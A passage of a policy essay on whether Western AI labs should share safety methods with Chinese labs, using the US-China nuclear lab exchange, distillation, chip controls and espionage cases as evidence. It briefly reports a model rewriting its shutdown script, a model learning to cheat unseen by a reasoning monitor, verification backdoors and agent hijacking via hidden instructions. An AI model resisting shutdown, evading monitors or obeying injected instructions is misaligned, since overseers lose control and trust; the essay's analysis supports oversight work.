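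This complicates Ding's theory. By 1994 American and Chinese scientists had been visiting each other for 16 years, and the contact had led the Chinese to offer to discuss the safety of their own warheads, as Ding would predict. But officials in Washington, who had not been part of those visits, ruled out discussing it. Technical contact may be necessary for sharing a complex technology, but it isn't enough if the people who build the trust aren't the ones who decide whether to share.

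The exchange achieved something within its limits. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China programmes, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Each side contributed its own equipment and staff, and no American money went to China. The main project, held near Beijing in the summer of 1998, demonstrated how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The Chinese provided the building, the material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans provided sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. Scientists from both countries wrote the specifications together.

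The vault security project probably went ahead because guarding a vault reveals little about a warhead. When the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines, to help distinguish blasting from nuclear tests, the Chinese institute that had run the country's tests declined. Prindle says it feared revealing how powerful past explosions had been.

The exchange ended because of a separate scandal over Chinese espionage. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It later widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories and concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* quotes the committee's judgment that Chinese penetration of the laboratories "almost certainly continues today". The report,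 completed in January 1999, and the newspaper stories around it caused a political uproar.

In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, and thought the information had probably sped up parts of China's weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and noted that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. The exchange's joint work can't have been the source of the leak that started the scandal, because an informant handed over the evidence in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. The timing doesn't rule out the earlier visits as the source, although Hecker says nobody has ever proved the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

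The Cox report also suggested that contacts under the exchange had been uncontrolled. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), written at Livermore, disputes this, saying that elaborate controls were in place from the beginning. Hecker and Livermore were defending their own programme, but Prindle described the same controls in 1998, before anyone had attacked the programme.

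Washington discouraged further contact, and Beijing cut off the American laboratories. Hecker tried to restart the exchange in 2004. The Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Qian wouldn't give way, partly for personal reasons. The Chinese public had believed the Cox report too, and the scientists who had built the country's bombs found that even friends and relatives now thought they had stolen the designs.

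Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016. Yanliang Pan, Hecker's co-author on a companion history, cites the nuclear record in the Foreign Service Journal (2026) as evidence that steady technical diplomacy benefits both countries. Universities kept some contact with the weapons scientists. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as nuclear terrorism. Official engagement has since broken down again, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) attributes to strategic competition. In July 2026, NTI held unofficial talks at the training centre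 to keep the experts in touch.

The United States may not have kept China from getting permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, by refusing to share them. Hecker's team suspected in 1994 that Russia had already helped China with PALs. If so, the United States protected its own secrets but gave up a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

### Which AI techniques resemble a lock?

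Ding's distinction applies fairly well to AI. An AI method is like a basic lock if a competent engineer could apply it from a written description that doesn't reveal how the lab's own model was made. Examples include a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights, a filter on a company's servers, a shutdown switch that works from outside the model, and a form for reporting incidents. A Western lab can share all of these by publishing them, and much of this material is already public.

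Other methods, like a complex lock, depend on the whole system. Suppose an American lab wanted to help DeepSeek find out why V4 Pro sometimes rewrote the script that would have shut it down. The lab's engineers would want to see the training tasks, the rewards and the logs of earlier versions. DeepSeek would be showing a competitor its methods and failures, and the Americans would reveal through their questions what they knew about such failures. Monitoring agents and drawing out a model's full abilities raise the same problem. Open weights make it a little easier because the Americans could study the finished model, which was never possible with a Chinese warhead.

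Filtering dangerous material out of training data falls somewhere in between. The idea is easy to explain, but a detailed list of what to remove could also serve as a reading list for someone who wanted to build a weapon.

The comparison between alignment techniques and permissive action links (PALs) is misleading in other ways. Preference fine-tuning makes a model better at ordinary work, whereas a PAL doesn't make a warhead more powerful. A PAL is also hard to remove, unlike the refusals of an open-weight model, so the comparison fits a closed model on a guarded server much better than it fits most of what Chinese labs release. Engineers can check that a PAL works by entering the wrong code and seeing whether the weapon stays locked, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a model will keep obeying its operators once it is more capable.

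The American government owned the design of its locks, so Kennedy's officials could decide to disclose it, whereas most of today's safety methods belong to companies. A company that shared its methods would be helping a competitor for the same customers, a problem Los Alamos never had. Private ownership could also make contact simpler, because company researchers can more easily come as scientists than as officials. Before Hecker's trip to Mianyang, the physicist who had arranged the earlier visits advised him to choose one role, with "no mixing". A scientist could deal with the weapons academy directly, while an official would have to go through the military.

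The nuclear exchanges were also slow. Twenty years passed between the first Chinese delegation to Los Alamos and the demonstration near Beijing, while AI developers replace their models within months. RAND therefore recommends starting contact now, even if it means little more than attending the same meetings, so that the relationships exist if the two countries later need to share something difficult. It suggests starting with subjects such as incident reporting, where China has practical experience that Americans could learn from.

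Hecker's account also suggests that contact itself carries a risk. He believes the Chinese scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, checked computer codes against experiments and combined weapons work with basic science. Visitors pick up this kind of knowledge whatever the official topic is. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines, though mostly after 1999, when the exchange was over. Chinese AI developers are only months behind the best American ones, so they also have less of this knowledge left to learn than the weapons academy did in 1994, when Hecker found its facilities primitive.

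## The objection that sharing strengthens a rival

Opponents of sharing worry that it might help Chinese labs catch up with American ones, give China's armed forces better tools, and make it easier for the Communist Party to control what people read. Each worry needs its own answer, because a method with no military use could still help censors.

The worry that sharing would help Chinese developers catch up assumes that a lead of a few months matters, that Americans would use the lead for safety or security, and that sharing would shorten it.

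### How far behind are Chinese models?

The latest estimate is that the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the release of an open-weight model that scored as well. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because a month had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

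The gap looks about twice as long in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the highest score among open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Other testers got different answers. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on the US government's tests with those DeepSeek had reported. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AISI, covers only hacking. Epoch AI (2026) averaged the gap in general ability since January.

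| Source | Date (2026) | Model and subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests chosen by DeepSeek | 2 |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
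| Mantell and Stewart | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test written by CAISI, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train for public tests, and the questions also leak into training text by accident. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

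GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models in hacking than in general ability, so the idea that hacking is harder to copy probably doesn't explain the rest. The three-month and six-month estimates also concern different models from different companies, and Epoch AI published its hacking estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. A hacking test of K3.1 Pro wouldn't settle the matter, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

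The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports using the model through Moonshot's paid service as early as 23 October, when it would have been only 52 days behind by Raschka's method. On another index that day, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. However, American labs may have private models well ahead of anything they sell.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper urging democracies to protect their lead. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026) puts that lead at 12 to 24 months. None of the measurements above comes close to two years, and three to eight months is a fair estimate for released models.

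### What a lead of a few months is worth

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This argument has some merit, because a software company with a stronger model can find and fix a flaw before attackers can download a model that would also find it.

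But users have to get the fix in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment with security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3, a model half a year behind the leading models, turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

A lead could also give American labs time for safety research. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that American companies should slow down together even if China won't agree to, and considers how wide the gap would then be. If Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down as well. If they don't, a three-month lead allows a pause of about three months, and a shared method that saved Chinese labs two weeks would use up about a sixth of that time.

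American companies have given little sign that they would use their lead to make AI safer. The Future of Life Institute found that four of them have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. People in Washington may well think that a good use of a lead, but it doesn't make AI safer.

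RAND argues that even a few months could be an important advantage if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster. Epoch AI found that the four-month gap of early 2026 equaled about 8 points on its capabilities index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI systems took over much of the research and progress tripled, a four-month gap would equal about 24 points. But Chinese labs would have AI systems doing research too, so they would need less time to rediscover whatever Western labs withheld.

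### What distillation already transfers

Chinese developers can use distillation without waiting for a Western lab to share anything. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers and use the grades as rewards in training.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had disguised the source of their requests to get around its restrictions.

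The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek's researchers had responded to an earlier accusation in 2025, telling reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. Their denial does not cover DeepSeek's later models.

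Anthropic's figures count exchanges and don't show how much any model improved, but they are large for this kind of training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and even DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was several times that. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader. If so, DeepSeek benefited from Anthropic's preference training without being told how Anthropic does it.

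Distillation seems to pass on a model's abilities more readily than its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, it helped them develop exploits without refusing. A developer that copies another model chooses the questions and can discard the refusals. The article suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so far behind in hacking. American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave fewer answers to copy.

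If a Western lab shared its examples for training refusals, it would give Chinese developers something they don't get, or don't keep, from distillation, and it would add very little to their models' abilities. Sharing a better training algorithm, however, would give them an advantage they couldn't get from distillation, because a model's answers don't reveal how its maker trained it.

An opponent can fairly answer that Chinese labs' distillation of Western models does not justify sharing more with them, especially while Americans are trying to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a crackdown on distillation, and the Trump administration has considered sanctions on the labs it accuses, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,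 warned that such a crackdown, together with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If distillation stopped, shared methods would make up a larger part of what China gets from Western labs.

Chips probably matter more than either. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's witness at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei will have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. If Anthropic is right about chips, explaining how to train refusals would hardly affect the lead, but sharing a method that let Chinese labs train with much less computing power could affect it a good deal.

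### Would withholding methods only delay China?

RAND raises the possibility that China's skilled researchers would eventually discover most of what American researchers know, so that secrecy only delays them. The number of Chinese labs makes independent discovery more likely. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. If 20 labs work independently on a problem and each has a 5 percent chance of solving it in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds that month is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Many Chinese labs publish what they find, so one lab's solution can become available to all of them.

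The gap hasn't followed a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025, then narrowed to four to seven. But Epoch AI estimated the gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. Chinese labs have kept pace with the frontier without overtaking it, which suggests that they find or copy most methods within months.

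If a Chinese lab would take four months to work out a safety method, withholding it protects the American lead for that time but also leaves the lab's models without the method. That might be worth it for a training algorithm that also improves coding and mathematics. But withholding a method of removing dangerous biology from training data protects almost no lead, and anyone in the world could download a more dangerous model in the meantime.

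### Reliable models for armed forces

RAND warns that safer AI could make China a more formidable competitor, because a military commander wants much the same from a model as a hospital does. Both want it to follow instructions, report facts accurately and stop when told to, and alignment researchers are working on all three.

Chinese models may already be good enough for some of this work. The Washington think tank CNAS judged in *Red Lines* that they could support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow response times had kept them from wide deployment. This summary relies on a Chinese translation of the report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026).

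Resistance to agent hijacking probably has the most direct military value of any alignment technique a lab might share. If Chinese intelligence used an AI agent to read emails or documents, American forces could hijack it by hiding instructions in them, unless a Western lab had taught Chinese developers how to prevent this. The technique adds little to a model's general ability, so a lab that judged risk only by capability gains would wrongly treat it as one of the safest to share. Such attacks may already be getting harder without Western help, because the Chinese model GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack that CAISI tried on it.

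Most other safeguards would do little for an army. Soldiers planning an attack don't want a model that refuses to discuss weapons, and they could remove the refusals from an open-weight model. China's armed forces can also download models that Western developers have already aligned. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science and other institutions had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence. Such researchers can now download Amazon's Ergo, which is far stronger.

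Unreliable military AI would be dangerous for Americans too. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. But a person approving an attack still relies on the system's information. If the system mistakes an exercise for an invasion, human approval may not prevent a war.

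The military objection is therefore a good reason to withhold methods that protect agents from hostile manipulation or make them dependable in combat, but not biological safeguards or a form for reporting accidents. A Chinese company's promise to keep a method out of military hands wouldn't help much, since a Western lab couldn't check it and the company might be unable to refuse the army.

### Censorship and preference fine-tuning

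Preference fine-tuning works as well for Party doctrine as for liberal values. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the developers' choices or the government's rules explain part of it, beyond any bias in the training text.

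Western help with RLHF would add very little to Chinese labs' ability to censor their models. The government already requires them to do this, and they do it effectively in Chinese, as CAISI (2025) found with Kimi K2 Thinking. They can also use Western models for this purpose without the developers' cooperation. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably as training material.

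The same kind of training can undo the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on some 300 topics the Party censors. This version helps people who can download it, but hardly anyone who uses DeepSeek's own service in China.

Monitoring tools deserve more caution than training methods. Someone could take a filter that detects attempts to make a pathogen and retrain it to detect people organising a protest. Chinese companies have censored social media for many years and already have their own filters, so they would gain only better accuracy or lower costs. A lab could avoid most of the problem by sharing its biological test cases but not the filter's design.

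Some people at Western labs would refuse to help a censor even if their help made no difference. That is a reasonable moral position, and evidence about what Chinese labs can already do doesn't refute it. But the position applies much less to a method for keeping an agent from disabling its own shutdown switch, because such a method has no obvious use in censorship.

### Methods that come from China

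Western labs also learn from Chinese ones, and many have used DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization. Any developer could use Peking University's Safe RLHF. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, it explained how it had measured and reduced the model's hacking ability. Maier calls this account frank and unusual for a product launch, and it should interest American companies that release open weights. RAND points out that all three AI regulations China had by January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials and companies know things about running such a system that Americans are still debating.

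Western labs that refuse to share anything can still read this work as long as Chinese labs publish it. They would lose the unpublished part, such as what Moonshot tried before it found a way to remove hacking skills without damaging the model's ordinary coding. That loss could grow. Anthropic says in its policy paper that Chinese developers are disclosing less about their models and starting to keep some of them proprietary, as Sherwood News reported, and Beijing has proposed export controls on large language models. If Chinese labs stop publishing their safety methods, Western labs will have to ask for them and will probably have to offer something in return.

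## Counterintelligence risks when scientists meet

Researchers who want to learn what a rival lab left out of its papers have to talk to its scientists. Conversations are harder to control than papers because a lab can check a paper and delete a sentence before publishing it, while a scientist answering questions over dinner has only a second or two to decide what to leave out.

### How a talk about safety gives away other things

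In intelligence work, elicitation means drawing facts out of someone in ordinary conversation without appearing to ask for secrets. (AI testers use the same word for drawing out a model's full abilities.) An FBI leaflet lists common tricks, such as flattery, feigned ignorance and a deliberate mistake that an expert will want to correct. Another is to offer a high and a low guess and wait for a more exact one. At a workshop on monitoring, someone might remark that a filter must have needed between a thousand and a million training examples, and its designer might supply the real figure without thinking.

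Answering a sincere question can reveal just as much. Suppose a Chinese researcher asks why a monitor that read a model's written reasoning stopped catching the model's cheating. The lab may have penalised suspicious reasoning in training, so the model learned to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI published a result of this kind in 2025, so the general lesson is safe to repeat. But the researcher would naturally go on to ask what tasks the model was practising, how the lab scored them and how long the training ran before the problem appeared. Even if the researcher only wanted to fix their own lab's monitor, the answers would describe the training that made the model good at coding.

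Someone can also piece together a secret from details that seem harmless on their own. Suppose an engineer tells a session on accidents that a cooling failure stopped 2,000 chips, a tenth of the total. A colleague on another panel mentions that a monitor watched the training run for all 60 days, and a third says the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run took 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 operations, or about 4 × 10²⁵. Labs often keep this total secret, and none of the three disclosed it. A rival who knows the total can estimate how much of the model's strength came from better methods and how much from more computing.

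Meetings also help intelligence services find people to recruit. A conference programme shows who works on what, and a few conversations may show who is short of money or angry with an employer. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited an engineer from GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, to give a lecture. The engineer met Yanjun Xu there, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was using a false name. Xu later asked him for technical information and a list of the files on his work laptop, but by then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

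Recruiters also reach people outside scientific meetings. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years* concerns a young sailor whom prosecutors accused of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000. But security services worry about universities in particular. In April 2024 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned the leaders of major British universities that foreign states were targeting their research.

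Visits give people access to devices and buildings as well as conversation. A laptop left in a hotel room may hold unreleased code or the passwords to a company's servers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors checking a claim about a data centre could learn what hardware it contains, where it is vulnerable and how the owner protects it. An engineer who spent a month inside another lab repairing its training tasks could learn the same things.

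Finally, one side can hide a flaw in a tool that both sides build. If two labs write a program to check whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test, one lab could add an exception that makes the program report no problem whenever a certain phrase appears in the model's instructions. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of flaw a verification backdoor, because it would let a rival pretend to keep an agreement. A backdoor could also give its author access to any computer that runs the tool, which would be worse for the lab that trusted it.

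### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, stole far more from Google than anyone could learn in conversation. (He is not Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear locks.) Linwei Ding had worked since 2019 on the software that runs Google's data centres, so he was allowed to see the material he stole. It covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. This material was about building powerful AI systems and had little to do with making them safe.

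The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how prosecutors believed he took material from Google. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection even though Google logged file transfers. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files. About three weeks after he started uploading, he began receiving emails about a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up, at roughly $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and circulated a document saying that the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

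Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, while Ding was in China. According to the indictment, a colleague had been scanning his badge at an office entrance in the United States to make it look as if he was at work. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the earlier files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, and only then found the earlier files, 19 months after the first upload.

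In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

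Former Google engineer Ding's espionage conviction lasted less than seven months. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts in August and upheld the other seven counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

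On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding has appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

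A ban on safety meetings wouldn't have stopped this theft. Ding already worked at the company, and the prospect of running a start-up seems to have been enough to motivate him without an intelligence officer's involvement. A lab worried about losing its methods to China would probably do better to monitor what employees copy than to keep its alignment researchers away from conferences.

But the case is poor evidence that conversations are harmless. Ding left upload records, badge scans and emails that investigators could find. Someone who said too much at a workshop would leave no such records, and might not realise they had done it. So if no leak through an AI safety dialogue ever came to light, that would suggest the talks hadn't caused a loss on the scale of Ding's, but small leaks could have gone unnoticed.

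### What China's intelligence law requires

Western warnings about contact with Chinese colleagues often cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The article requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand this help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* adds that under Article 16 intelligence officers may enter restricted premises, question people and collect files.

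Scholars disagree about how far these duties go. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the *Financial Times* that Article 7 is "often misunderstood" and that the West exaggerates the Party's influence over companies. The law's text partly supports him. Article 7 requires cooperation only "according to law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) rejected Gu's view and called the law's power insidious and pervasive.

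*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) explains why the legal limits may not protect anyone. The law doesn't define intelligence work or explicitly allow people to refuse to help. The authorities can detain people who obstruct intelligence work, but the law doesn't specify whether declining a request counts as obstruction. A company could complain about an improper demand, but perhaps only to the agency that made it.

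Experts disagree about why the wording of China's intelligence law changed. The draft of May 2017 named companies among those who had to cooperate, while the final version refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the text, though he doubts that foreign businesses gained much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, thinks they deliberately chose a word that covers every kind of organisation. She reads the law as applying to Chinese citizens living abroad and to the Chinese branches of foreign companies, but not to the foreign parent companies. A Chinese parent company could also tell its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate, which would matter for ByteDance's safety researchers in California.

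Carlsson also argues that the wording makes little practical difference to Chinese citizens. They could rarely refuse the security services before 2017 either, because no independent court would have backed them. A foreign passport does not fully protect someone, since the authorities can put pressure on them through relatives or property in China.

A Western lab planning a meeting should say only what it could accept the Chinese state hearing, because a Chinese scientist may sincerely promise to keep a conversation private and still be unable to keep the promise. However, a legal power to demand help isn't evidence that anyone has used it on a particular person. The American counterintelligence agency NCSC (2023) was suitably cautious when it warned that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of US firms in China to assist intelligence work. That warning was about business, so researchers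 can learn little from it about how often the state questions academics after a conference.

### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried treating academic ties with China as a security problem. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The case against Xu was part of it, but prosecutors also charged university scientists with concealing from American grant agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding, often without accusing them of stealing or passing on secrets.

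Several of these cases collapsed. The government said Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, had hidden his ties to a university in Beijing while working on NASA projects. His first trial ended without a verdict. The judge then acquitted him on every charge, in a ruling reproduced in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after charging him.

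The China Initiative did secure some convictions, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury found guilty of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme. But MIT Technology Review examined the initiative's cases in late 2021 and found that prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, and that nearly 90 percent of all defendants were of Chinese heritage. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, and the official who announced the decision said it had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

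*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and an organisation that opposed the China Initiative had distributed the survey. But Xie's group also examined the addresses on published papers and found that growing numbers of these scientists were moving back to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for some of this.

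This matters for AI safety because many researchers at American labs come from China. They can follow a technical discussion in Chinese and may know people at the labs in Beijing, so they are often the best people to send. They also face the greatest personal risk if someone later decides the meeting was improper. Such suspicion outlasted the initiative. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria remarked that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country. Ding had stolen from Google, though, so unfair suspicion of some scientists can coexist with real theft by others.

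### What Americans learn, and what Chinese hosts fear

Information also flows from China to the United States. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends official AI talks by arguing that they show Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), she asks whether the United States wants to lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official could quote that remark as a reason to cancel the talks.

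The nuclear visits gave China grounds for the same worry. Hecker recounts that Harold Agnew, the former head of Los Alamos, told his hosts at the Lop Nur test site that he was interested in geology. He picked up some drilled rock samples and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse. The kind of rock affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes the ground, so the samples could help Americans judge the size of Chinese tests from far away. The hosts asked Agnew many questions about American weapons, and Agnew says he told them very little.

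The Chinese scientists had concealed things too. At a buffet dinner in Washington in 1979, Agnew told a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang that his own interest was defence science. He didn't know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Yang Fujia, the university physicist who arranged many of the visits, also had ties to the weapons programme, but those ties became widely known only when he died in 2022. Both sides used scientific contact to gather information, but the contact still led to useful work on securing nuclear material.

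Visitors may notice weaknesses that their hosts would never report. In 1994, Hecker saw that safety and security practices were lax or missing at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing. Someone who spent a day at a Chinese AI lab might likewise learn how many people work on alignment and whether anybody reads the test results before a release. Outsiders can't learn either from a published model.

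Chinese researchers also have reason to fear their own government. A 2023 revision of the counterespionage law extended it from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security. Carlsson notes that a newer category, "work secrets", covers less sensitive information that might cause harm if leaked. An engineer from Moonshot who explained why a safeguard had failed would find it hard to know whether that broke these rules. China has also used the counterespionage law to detain foreigners working there. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly in case they gave away secrets.

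### Precautions and their costs

The easiest precaution is to agree on a list of topics beforehand. A session on how to report accidents can leave out how the failed model was trained, and participants can politely decline any question outside the list. But the organisers have to guess which questions will matter, and if the training turns out to have caused the accident, the list will exclude the most useful part of the discussion.

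A lab can also have one person review every talk before the trip. That reviewer might notice that three talks together reveal the size of a training run, which the individual speakers can't see. But review takes time, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the work will tend to forbid whatever looks unfamiliar. According to Hecker, bureaucracy hampered the nuclear laboratories' exchange. In AI, advice that waits half a year for approval may be about a system that nobody uses any more.

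Restricting scientists to published material removes most of the counterintelligence risk, but also much of the reason to meet. They can still explain a paper better in person than on the page and say which published methods seem most promising, but they can't discuss unpublished know-how.

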